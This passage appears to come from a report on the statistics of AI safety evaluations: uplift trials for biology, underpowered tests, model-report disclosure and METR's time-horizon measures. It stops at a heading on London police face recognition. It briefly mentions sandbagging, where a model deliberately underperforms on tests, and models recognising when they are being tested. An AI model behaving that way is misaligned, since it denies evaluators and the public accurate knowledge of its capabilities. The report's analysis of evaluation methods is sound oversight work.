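
The argument for correcting for multiple tests is that 50 independent tests of a useless chatbot would have a 92% chance of producing at least one false alarm. OpenAI listed five measures without naming a main one, so a critic could choose total accuracy after seeing that its result was favorable. The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when results tend to rise and fall together, as they probably do when the same people complete every task, which is a reason to use a milder correction rather than none.

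Some of Marcus's own evidence shows why caution is needed. He pointed out that on each of the five tasks, more biologists reached a score of 8 with GPT-4 than without it, and compared this to five coin tosses landing the same way, which has a 1 in 32 chance. But the same 50 biologists did all five tasks, so if the GPT-4 group happened to include better biologists, it could lead on every one. He also noted that on one task, four biologists reached that score with GPT-4 and one did without it. With 25 people in each group, a gap at least that large in GPT-4's favor would arise by chance about 17% of the time.

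A correction can make a safety test stricter or more lenient, depending on what the evaluator presumes. In the tests for absent capabilities described earlier, the evaluator presumes that the model is dangerous, so correcting makes it harder to declare the model safe. In an uplift trial, the evaluator usually presumes that the chatbot makes no difference, so correcting makes it harder to find harm. OpenAI recognized this problem, writing that missing a real risk may be much worse than raising a false alarm. Marcus proposed a larger trial of experts with a single test chosen in advance, which would need no correction.

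### The eight-week laboratory trial

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) chose their main test in advance. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, who spent eight weeks working in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading chatbots of mid-2025, with safety filters turned off, and 76 to use the internet alone. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks, which together stood in for making a virus but used low-risk materials.

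| Outcome | With AI | Without AI | Risk ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| Micropipetting | 82% | 78% | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |

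Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The risk ratio, which is the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it, had an interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with AI either halving or doubling the success rate.

The interval is this wide because so few people succeeded. If *a* of *n*₁ people succeed in one group and *b* of *n*₂ in the other, the standard error of the logarithm of the risk ratio is roughly

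√(1/*a* − 1/*n*₁ + 1/*b* − 1/*n*₂)

The terms 1/*a* and 1/*b* dominate when successes are rare. With four and five successes, the standard error is 0.65, so the 95% interval runs from the estimate divided by about 3.6 to the estimate multiplied by about 3.6. That gives 0.22 to 2.8, close to the published interval, which Hong and colleagues calculated with a more exact method.

Even if AI doubled the true success rate from 4% to 8%, the AI group would have fewer successes than the other group in about one in ten trials. Two more successes in the AI group would have changed the ratio from 0.79 to 1.18.

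The trial was more informative about the absolute difference between the groups. The success rate was 1.4 percentage points lower with AI, with a 95% interval from 9.9 points lower to 6.9 points higher. This rules out the 21.6-point improvement that the researchers had planned to detect. The result would reassure an evaluator willing to tolerate an increase of ten points, but it would be inconclusive for one willing to tolerate a relative increase of 50%. Hong and colleagues do not state a tolerance, so readers have to choose their own.

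### How the trial lost its power

In planning the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of participants would complete the core tasks without AI and 40.4% with it. At those rates, about 75 people per group would give the trial 90% power. Roughly 14 people would have succeeded without AI and 31 with it, and the interval would have extended by a factor of 1.7 in each direction instead of 3.6.

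Two of the three core tasks were much harder than expected. Among people without AI, only 18% succeeded at molecular cloning, compared with an expected 58.5%, and only 12% succeeded at virus production, compared with an expected 42%. Because participants had to succeed at all three tasks, these low rates left very few who could complete the set.

Hong and colleagues later recalculated the trial's power from the 6.6% success rate they had observed without AI. The trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), which would have raised the success rate to about 12.3%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds.

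Outside experts and superforecasters also overestimated how often novices would succeed. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the success rates. Thirty were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, and the rest were experts in biosecurity or virology. The median forecasts were 12% success without AI and 27% with it. The superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8% and 16%. But even if the true rate with AI had been 16%, the chance of four or fewer successes among the 77 participants using AI would have been less than 1%.

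The results contradict the forecasts of how many novices would succeed with AI, but not the forecasts of how much AI would multiply the success rate. The forecast rise from 12% to 27% is a ratio of 2.25, which is inside the trial's interval. The tasks proved harder than expected for everyone.

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters about the risk of a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028. After learning the trial's results, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered again lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Lowering the estimate could be reasonable whatever effect AI had, because the trial showed that few novices could do this work in eight weeks.

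Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters to imagine a future trial with success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without it. The forecasters' median estimate of the outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so in their judgment a fivefold gain in laboratory success would roughly double the risk. The actual trial's interval rules out a fivefold gain from the chatbots of mid-2025, at least for novices working under its conditions.

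### Partial successes and the pooled estimate

Cell culture gave the clearest sign that AI helped, because more than half of the participants succeeded at it. The difference between the groups with and without AI had a P value of 5.9%, so it was not significant at the usual 5% cutoff. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80% succeeded with AI and 63% without it. This difference was significant, with a P value of 2.5%, although the risk ratio had only risen from 1.25 to 1.28.

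Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several tasks, reasoning that each task reflects a different skill. A Bonferroni correction for their four secondary-outcome tasks would have lowered the significance cutoff to 1.25%, and neither cell-culture comparison would have met it. The second comparison also leaves out people who dropped out or missed too many sessions, which could bias the result because AI may have affected who stayed. But in the full sample, people with AI succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner, which points in the same direction as the two comparisons.

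The AI group also got further on tasks that people did not finish. Hong and colleagues divided four tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group than of the group without AI reached every step except the final step of molecular cloning. In a statistical model of progress, the probability that AI helped people advance was 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

The count of 21 out of 22 makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the steps are not independent. A person who gets far in a task counts as a success at every earlier step. Reaching an early step may also be weak evidence that a person will finish. In molecular cloning, people with AI made their first request for materials sooner, but the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates.

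After seeing how few people had succeeded, Hong and colleagues decided to combine all five tasks in a partially pooled model to get more out of the data. The model estimates that AI multiplies success on a "typical" task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval (the range to which the model assigns 95% probability) of 0.74 to 2.62. The interval for the trial's main result has the same upper end, but it describes completion of all three core tasks rather than success on a hypothetical new task.

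In the model, the probability that AI helps is 85.5%. If the model's uncertainty is roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, which fits the published figures, there is about a 13% chance that AI more than doubles success on a typical task. An evaluator concerned about a doubling would probably not find that result reassuring.

Pooling assumes that the effects of AI on the five tasks are related, so that results for cell culture are evidence about virus production. It also assumes that the hypothetical new task resembles these five. One reason to doubt this is that the chatbots gave participants useful instructions for cell culture but often gave them incorrect DNA sequences and materials for molecular cloning. Five tasks are also too few to show reliably how much the effects vary between tasks, so the estimate depends partly on what the modelers assumed about that variation.

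These assumptions change the result for the main outcome. The raw data give a risk ratio of 0.79 for the three core tasks, which suggests that AI slightly hindered people. The pooled model gives 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. The pooled estimate may well be better, since 0.79 is based on nine successes, but readers need both because a large part of the difference comes from information borrowed from other tasks.

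### Subgroups on a single task

Hong and colleagues also checked whether AI helped some kinds of people more than others, but only for cell culture, because too few people had succeeded at the harder tasks. They compared people by nonverbal reasoning, earlier experience with biology, earlier experience with chatbots, and number of YouTube searches, and concluded that the analyses "identified no subgroups showing substantially different treatment effects".

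The estimates do not show that the effects were similar. The ratio of odds ratios for experience with chatbots was 0.57, so the odds ratio for AI was 43% lower for each additional standard deviation of experience. The raw results for cell culture give an overall odds ratio of about 1.8. Taken at face value, these estimates imply an odds ratio of about 3.1 for someone one standard deviation below average in experience, and 1.0, or no benefit, for someone one standard deviation above.

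That pattern may be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from 0.28 to 1.16. The interval for biology experience is about as wide, from 0.34 to 1.36. Both intervals are compatible with no difference between subgroups, and also with differences that would matter a great deal to someone judging which novices a chatbot makes more dangerous. Hong and colleagues could have reported that the trial was too small to tell whether AI helped some subgroups more than others.

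They drew a similarly unsupported conclusion about how much people used the chatbots. In the discussion, they write that participants who used them more "did not perform better". Their table shows that the odds of success at cell culture were 39% higher for each standard deviation of additional use, with an interval from 29% lower to 173% higher. Heavier users did perform better in the sample, but the interval is too wide to tell whether that reflects a real relationship.

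### From the results table to the public account

Hong and colleagues report the main risk ratio and its interval, 0.24 to 2.62, in their results table. Their abstract gives the two success rates and the P value but omits this interval, and the only interval there is for the pooled estimate. They end the abstract by writing that the chatbots "did not substantially increase" completion of complex laboratory procedures but were associated with a modest benefit.

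But a doubling would be substantial, and the main result does not rule one out. In the discussion, Hong and colleagues write that AI access "did not improve completion" of the core tasks, although they warn in the same sentence that the low number of successes limits what the trial can show.

Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, was more open about the uncertainty in its post for general readers, explaining that the confidence intervals were wide and that one or two lucky participants could swing the result. But it gave a range of 0.69 to 2.4 for the uplift without saying that this came from the pooled model, and it did not mention the much wider interval from the trial itself.

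Active Site also wrote that the result gave "some confidence there was not a large effect". That depends on what counts as large. The range in the post includes a 2.25-fold increase in the success rate, which the median forecasters had expected from AI and which many readers would call large.

In a post for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, a researcher who helped run the trial describes the main result as the lack of a "significant effect", but adds that the trial suggests current risk is lower than most experts had inferred from chatbots' scores on biology tests. The researcher also warns that such trials may underestimate how much chatbots can help people in the real world, and should not be the only basis for judging risk.

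One reason for that warning is that an uplift trial measures participants' skill with a chatbot as well as the chatbot's abilities. Participants had four hours of training, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a chatbot spot a problem. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate.

### A large effect on computer-based tasks

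Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect when novices answered questions and solved problems on a computer. With AI, they were 4.16 times as accurate as without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the eight sets of tasks also had results from experts using only the internet, and the novices with AI beat the experts on three of those.

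This study had only 57 participants. Ten people without a science background each answered many questions, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47, who had scientific and programming backgrounds, typically did one longer task each, with or without AI. A small study can still reach a clear result if the effect is large and it collects many answers, but ten people are a narrow basis for conclusions about novices in general.

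The two 2026 studies measured different outcomes, so their results are compatible. A chatbot can supply the answer to a written question, and Zhang and colleagues found that chatbots working alone often did better than the novices who used them. Some of the uplift may therefore come from people repeating what the chatbot told them. Completing a laboratory task also takes manual skill and the ability to notice when something has gone wrong. Pooling the two kinds of task into one "biology" figure would hide either the clear result on written tasks or the uncertainty about laboratory work.

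The difference is reassuring only to the extent that a lack of hands-on skill limits attackers. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by RAND, question the common assumption that such skill, which is learned mainly through practice, is a strong barrier. They cite a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb, and warn that relying on this barrier in safety assessments may create a false sense of security. One case cannot show how often novices would succeed, but it is a reason not to treat the laboratory trial as conclusive.

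### What a more conclusive trial would take

Chatbots also change faster than researchers can test them. Four new frontier models came out while the laboratory trial was running, according to METR, and participants gained access to two of them partway through. The result is therefore an average over a changing set of chatbots, the newest from August 2025. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews about such problems with 16 people who work on uplift trials. Emerging solutions include test systems that track versions, and shared libraries of standard tasks.

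In the post for METR, the researcher proposes running large trials about twice a year to check whether quicker tests can be trusted, because a trial takes too long to run between finishing a model and releasing it. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. The researcher considers a shortage of skilled staff a bigger obstacle than the cost, most of which stays the same however many models the participants use.

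A repeat trial of the same size could easily be inconclusive again. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, a one-sided test at the 5% level needs about 250 people in each group for 80% power to detect a doubling of that rate. If AI makes no difference, ruling out a doubling would take about 360 per group.

Smaller improvements are even harder to detect. After learning the original trial's result, forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected 7% of people with AI to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. If 6.6% still succeeded without AI, a trial would need about 510 people per group, nearly seven times as many as the original, to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase to 11%. Hong and colleagues suggest giving participants more time, which could reduce the number needed by raising success rates but would make each trial take longer.

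## What model reports say about dangers they could not test conclusively

Developers release new models every few months, which leaves no time for a laboratory trial with hundreds of people in each group. They mostly use quicker tests and publish the results in model reports, also called system cards or model cards. People choosing a model commonly rely on these results instead of running their own tests, as Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*.

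### Why a result may be missing

A model report may contain no conclusive result for a danger such as chemical weapons. The developer may not have tested for it, may have collected too little data, may be withholding the result for security reasons, or may have decided that the danger is irrelevant. These situations can look alike in the report but call for different responses. The developer can run a missing test or enlarge a small one. If it withholds a result, an outsider needs to have seen it, and if it considers the danger irrelevant, it needs to give an argument that others can check.

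Anthropic did not test Claude Sonnet 4.5 for chemical weapons risks, according to a table from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies. Anthropic has said it initially focused on biological weapons because of their potential consequences. But the safeguards it introduced in 2025 address chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together, so readers could easily assume that the results of biology tests apply to all four.

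Google DeepMind ran Gemini 2.5 Pro on five tasks from a test of AI research skills and left out two because of security concerns about internet access. It disclosed the omission, so readers know which part of the test is missing.

Too little data is harder to notice than no data, because the model report still contains a result. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons that Anthropic used to test Claude Opus 4. If a model answered 20 of 33 questions correctly, or 61%, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 42% to 77%. A developer that considered 70% dangerous could not tell from that score whether the model's true accuracy was at least 70%.

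Some developers disclose that they have withheld material. Anthropic (2025) removed passages from a pilot risk report because they could have helped people misuse a model or were commercially sensitive. It showed METR the full text and asked whether the removals were appropriate. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report lists a redacted appendix in its table of contents, so readers can see that something is missing. OpenAI tested GPT-5's knowledge of practical laboratory work partly with unpublished questions, so outsiders cannot easily judge how difficult or relevant the questions were.

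Clear examples of a danger judged irrelevant are rarer. The closest in the Future of Life Institute's table is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on tests. OpenAI decided that sandbagging did not qualify for its formal list of tracked dangers, but said the problem needed work now and tested GPT-5 for it. A reader who saw only the formal list would not know that OpenAI had considered sandbagging.

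Readers often cannot tell which explanation applies. Meta wrote that experts had designed tests of whether Llama 4 could help people plan or carry out chemical and biological attacks, but it did not disclose their methods or scope. Three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, did not mention any of the table's four threat categories in their reports.

| Threat category | Developers that mention it | Developers that do not |
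|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | 5 of 8 | DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba |
| Cyberattacks | 5 of 8 | DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba |
| AI that conducts AI research | 3 of 8 | Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba |
| Scheming and misalignment | 4 of 8 | Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba |

Of the 32 combinations of developer and category, 15 are missing, and 12 of those belong to the three Chinese developers. The models date from 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them. The table records only what developers disclosed, so it may omit tests they ran. It also credits Meta with a category about which Meta disclosed almost nothing.

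### What audits of model reports found

In October 2025, Reed and colleagues compared three model reports with STREAM, a standard they had helped write for reporting chemical and biological tests. They chose the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro because these were among the most detailed available.

Three reviewers judged whether the developer had fully, partly or not at all met each criterion for each test in each report. Usually two of them scored a test independently, and then all three settled disagreements. For Gemini, only one did the initial scoring. Before finalizing their assessments, the reviewers sent them to the companies and considered any objections.

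Together, the three reports met 16 of the 23 criteria at least partly, eight of them fully. This counts a criterion as met if any one report met it. On individual tests, counting criteria met fully or partly, Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 applicable criteria, Google at most 5 of 19, and OpenAI 11 of 20 on one test and 8 of 22 on another. Reed and colleagues left out some companies for publishing too little to compare, so the industry as a whole probably did worse.

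STREAM asks developers to report how many questions a test has, how many times they ran it and how uncertain the score is. It also asks them to state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, what evidence would have changed their conclusion, and whether they wrote this down in advance. With these details, a reader can judge whether a result is inconclusive.

Google's report gave labeled confidence intervals for a test of virology skills, while Anthropic's and OpenAI's reports did not for their versions of the test. None of the three developers specified concretely what would have changed its overall conclusion. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests but did not explain how the results would combine. OpenAI used "indicative thresholds" internally. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing these but do not ask for rigid rules, since developers may have good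 reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole.

The STREAM checklist has no criterion for reporting how likely a test was to detect a capability of a stated size. A developer could report 33 questions and a very wide interval, and so meet the criteria on sample size and uncertainty, without telling readers that the test was inconclusive.

The format of a test's questions can matter more than their number. On the virology test, OpenAI asked models to pick one correct answer from several, and reported that o3 scored 59%, the same as an earlier model, o1. When the test's makers later required models to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Scores on the easier version may have reached their ceiling, in which case more questions of the same kind would only have measured the apparent lack of progress more precisely.

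Leaving out comparisons with human experts can also mislead readers. According to the Future of Life Institute, Gemini 2.5 Pro remained below Google's alert threshold for weapons risks. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores to Google's results, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others, though the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test. These scores do not prove that the model was dangerous, but they make it difficult to use the tests as evidence that it was safe. The two audits also disagree about what the same document contains. The Future of Life Institute credits Google with human and expert baselines, while Reed and colleagues found no comparison with experts.

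Reuel and colleagues published a much broader study in November 2025. They scored 186 reports that developers issued at release and 183 later sources, mostly by outside evaluators, on seven social impacts. One was performance disparity, or whether a model works less well for some groups of people. They also interviewed developers.

Reuel and colleagues found that developers' reporting on social impacts was sparse and often superficial, and that it had declined over time on bias and environmental impact. Outside evaluators covered bias, harmful content and performance disparities more broadly and rigorously. This difference may partly reflect how the researchers chose their sources. They searched for outside papers by topic and kept only peer-reviewed ones, but they included developers' reports whether or not those reports covered the topic.

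Reed and colleagues had the impression that model reports were becoming more detailed. Developers may be writing more about weapons but less about bias. In interviews, developers said they often gave social-impact disclosures low priority unless customers or regulators required them. Someone who wants to know how a model treats a small language community may therefore have to rely on outsiders, who lack much of the developer's information.

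### Wording that sounds like a finding

Even when a developer mentions a danger, vague wording can hide the lack of a conclusion. Meta tested whether Llama 4 could "meaningfully increase" what attackers can do. "Meaningfully" implies that some increase is acceptable, but without a number readers cannot tell whether a meaningful increase is 10% or tenfold.

If a developer reports that its tests detected no meaningful uplift, the statement could mean that the data ruled out every increase large enough to matter, or only that the tests failed to find one. The same statement would have been true of the eight-week laboratory trial, although its main result did not rule out a doubling of the success rate.

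A more useful statement would compare the data with a stated tolerance. For example, a developer might write that it considers a 50% increase in success unacceptable, but that its trial could not rule out a 162% increase, so the result is inconclusive. The developer would then have to choose a tolerance and defend it.

The phrase "consistent with" also needs careful reading, because it is true of an inconclusive result too. Anthropic used it in 2026 about an outside test of Claude Mythos 5. The same case shows what happens when a test becomes too easy.

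### A test that ran out of hard tasks

METR measures AI models by their time horizon. It gives a model software tasks, estimates how long each would take a human expert, and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A simple version of the calculation is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *t* is the time a human needs, *h* is the model's time horizon and β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%.

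Estimating a model's time horizon takes tasks that it fails as well as tasks it completes. If a model completed all 31 long tasks in a set, its true success rate on similar tasks would be at least 91% at 95% confidence, but its time horizon could be almost any length greater than theirs. A perfect score on a test of dangerous skills therefore puts no upper bound on the model's ability, unlike a clean record on harmful requests, which does put one on how often the model complies.

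METR has had too few long tasks for some time. In January 2026, it expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take a human at least eight hours from 14 to 31. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the 95% interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. METR still called such intervals "very wide".

The improvement did not last. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reported in March that the estimate for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end was 5.5 times the estimate, a higher ratio than for Opus 4.5 before the enlargement. The estimate was only 2.3 times the lower end, because the collection had plenty of shorter tasks to show that the model was at least that capable.

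Time horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, so an interval that wide spans about two years of progress. In January, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40. By March, the data could not rule out that a model had already passed 40 hours. Cotra does not take the 12-hour figure literally, partly because METR had to guess how long people would need for many of the longest tasks. METR acknowledged in its February progress report that even the enlarged task collection was nearly saturated.

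The number of tasks also overstates how much data there is. According to METR's March 2026 note, they come from only about 80 families of related tasks, and a model that completes one task in a family may be more likely to complete the others. The note also examined different ways of calculating the horizon, one of which ignores the part of each task's length beyond eight hours. That would lower the estimates by 10% to 15%, which is small compared with the interval for Opus 4.6.

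Other researchers have found larger sources of doubt. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) included the uncertainty in the human completion times, which widened the intervals by 14%. If those times were all too long or all too short by the typical difference between people, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The trend is therefore much more reliable than any one model's horizon, but a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know that model's horizon.

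The same proportional increase in time horizon can also represent different amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyzed results from 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking a person from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

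By June 2026, METR could no longer find an upper bound on a new model's capabilities with its tests. It ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, a small set meant to give a quick upper bound, and the model solved some that no public model evaluated by METR had solved. METR wrote that it would need more hard tasks to find one. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. METR based this judgment on the model's mistakes, the trend in earlier models and some information from Anthropic.

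In its report on Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the model remained well below the company's human engineers and on the expected trend, and that METR's testing "was consistent with this conclusion". This is accurate, since METR had called its results consistent with a model roughly on trend, but the passage omits METR's statement that the tests had found no upper bound. A reader could easily think that METR had ruled out the model being above the trend.

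METR's later wording is harder to misread. In its November summary of tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR began its verdict with "We are uncertain", then said it thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. That month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) of METR wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure.

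### When doubt counts as danger

A developer can also respond to an inconclusive test by treating the model as if it had the dangerous capability. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of safeguards than it had used before. Because the model's test results had improved, Anthropic could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education develop weapons. Anthropic had not shown that the model could do this, and it described the decision as precautionary.

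OpenAI did the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could browse the web and use other software. The company had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the system as highly capable in biology and chemistry and applied the corresponding safeguards. It soon put GPT-5 in the same class.

Uplift trials usually place the burden of proof on showing that a model is dangerous, so a small trial favors the developer. Both companies reversed that burden. Anthropic's policy at the time required it to act as if a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show otherwise. Under that rule, a small or badly designed test leaves the restrictions in place, which gives the developer a reason to run a better one.

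The rule also gives inconclusive results a practical consequence, which a caveat in a model report does not. But it can create a different misunderstanding, because readers who see only the classification "high capability" cannot tell whether tests demonstrated a danger or failed to rule one out. A developer can avoid this by publishing the reason with the classification, as Anthropic did for Opus 4.

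### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic later changed its policy to give more weight to an overall assessment of risk. It kept the safety levels as names for sets of safeguards but stopped using them for capability thresholds. Anthropic now covers all its models in regular Risk Reports, and in the report on each new model it explains how that model changes the risks.

It has become less clear what follows from an inconclusive result. Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons, but judged that it did not cross the threshold for helping to develop new ones. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In 2025, Anthropic had applied stricter safeguards because of comparable doubt about a lower threshold. The cases differ, since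 Mythos 5 already had the safeguards meant for known weapons. But in 2025 Anthropic acted because it could not rule out the danger, while for Mythos 5 it relied on its judgment of what was more likely.

By September 2026, Anthropic was even less sure whether its models could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. According to the broadcaster WDBO, it said that its 2025 models had been well below that level of capability, but that for current models "the evidence is no longer certain".

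Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is an example of the newer approach to uncertainty. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It made the change because of uncertainty, although it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". Anthropic responded to the uncertainty by raising the rating one step instead of adding a new set of safeguards.

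Verbal ratings also make it hard to check how pieces of evidence combine. Anthropic concluded that severe, pervasive misalignment it had not noticed was "very unlikely", based on four arguments that it thought each made such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". The arguments included its experience with earlier models and its tests of the current ones. Four findings that each cut the odds threefold would together cut them 81-fold if they were independent, but perhaps by little more than threefold if they shared a blind spot. Anthropic listed one possible blind spot among its limitations, that models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

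*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it was less confident about an unreleased model than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". Anthropic had also updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons since the February report, so readers cannot directly compare its February and August verdicts on those threats.

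METR reviewed the August report in two parts. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or remove any part of the review, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

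For the second part, on automated research, Anthropic gave METR extensive additional non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models as of mid-July was low. But the reviewers thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which would have been enough to treat it as crossed under the rule Anthropic followed in May 2025.

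METR also considered the risk low, which is a good argument for the newer approach. A model can cross a capability threshold and still pose little danger if its developer restricts and monitors it well, and an early warning threshold should come well before catastrophe. But an overall judgment is harder for outsiders to test. METR already had this problem with the February report, where it agreed that the risk from automated research was very low but found that the evidence Anthropic had presented did not adequately support that conclusion.

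METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also concerned the February report. The reviewers had seen five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version and had received answers to more than two dozen questions. They tried to mark where their conclusions depended on non-public evidence, so that readers would know where they still had to trust METR. For the August report, METR also obtained the right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything from METR's review and whether important findings depended on the removed material.

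### The costs of precaution and of silence

Precaution slows developers down and loses them sales, and filters strict enough to stop attackers will also block some legitimate scientists. According to Axios, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in 2026 because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. One commentator told Axios that if other companies held back and Anthropic did not, Anthropic would probably gain a decisive lead. That is one person's opinion, but the worry is reasonable, because a cautious developer bears all the losses from its caution while everyone shares the benefit.

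Whether precaution is justified depends again on *L*, here the number of times worse it is to leave a dangerous model unprotected than to restrict an acceptable one. A developer should restrict the model whenever the chance that it is dangerous exceeds 1/(1 + *L*), which is about 1% when *L* is 100 and about 17% when *L* is 5.

The earlier example compared a dangerous model with an acceptable one that did harm half as often. If the dangerous model did harm once in 1,000 prompts, a clean result on 520 prompts lowered the chance of danger from 50% to 44%, which would justify restrictions at either value of *L*. If it did harm once in 100 prompts, the same result lowered the chance to 7%, which would justify restrictions only at the higher value. Reasonable people can disagree about *L*, especially for safeguards that hinder medical research, but a developer that treats an inconclusive result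 as safe has also chosen a value, usually without stating it.

Precaution protects people only where the safeguards operate. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on 133 million chats with its contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. The public learned in May 2025 that Anthropic had adopted stricter safeguards, but learned of this gap only from the August 2026 report. A precautionary label can also falsely reassure readers who assume that the safeguards cover every use of the model.

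Openness also gives critics material to use against the developer. In *Anthropic Risk Report: August 2026*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found some of the disclosures alarming, but his view of Anthropic became moderately more favorable because it had revealed much that it did not have to. Other readers may conclude that the company that discloses the most problems has the most dangerous models.

Secrecy is sometimes justified because the details of a weapons test could help an attacker. But Reed and colleagues suggest that developers can usually publish an example question with the most sensitive parts removed, and let an outside party check the rest and publicly vouch for it. The number of questions and the width of the interval will rarely help anyone build a weapon, so security is a poor reason to omit them.

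A precautionary rule can also backfire if it applies only to dangers that a developer has tested, because a developer with an inconclusive test for biological weapons would have to restrict its model, while one that never tested could release its model freely. Such a rule would place no restrictions on the three Chinese developers in the Future of Life Institute's table that mentioned no tests in any category. The rule would reward testing only if it also treated a missing test as a reason for doubt.

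## Police face recognition in London and the handful of false matches

Police face recognition software wrongly matches so few people that thousands of trials may yield fewer than ten false matches to study. Collecting more data is harder for its evaluators than for a language model developer, who can often run more prompts when a test is inconclusive. The Metropolitan Police (the Met), London's main force, has twice reported on bias using numbers this small.

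Live face recognition compares the faces of people walking past a camera with a watchlist of photographs of people the police are looking for. The software gives each comparison a similarity score and alerts officers if the score passes the match threshold. The officers then decide whether to stop the person. A false alert, or false match, occurs when the passer-by is not the person in the photograph. Raising the threshold reduces false alerts but also means the software misses more wanted people. A longer watchlist increases false alerts because the software compares each passer-by with more faces.

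### The 2023 laboratory test

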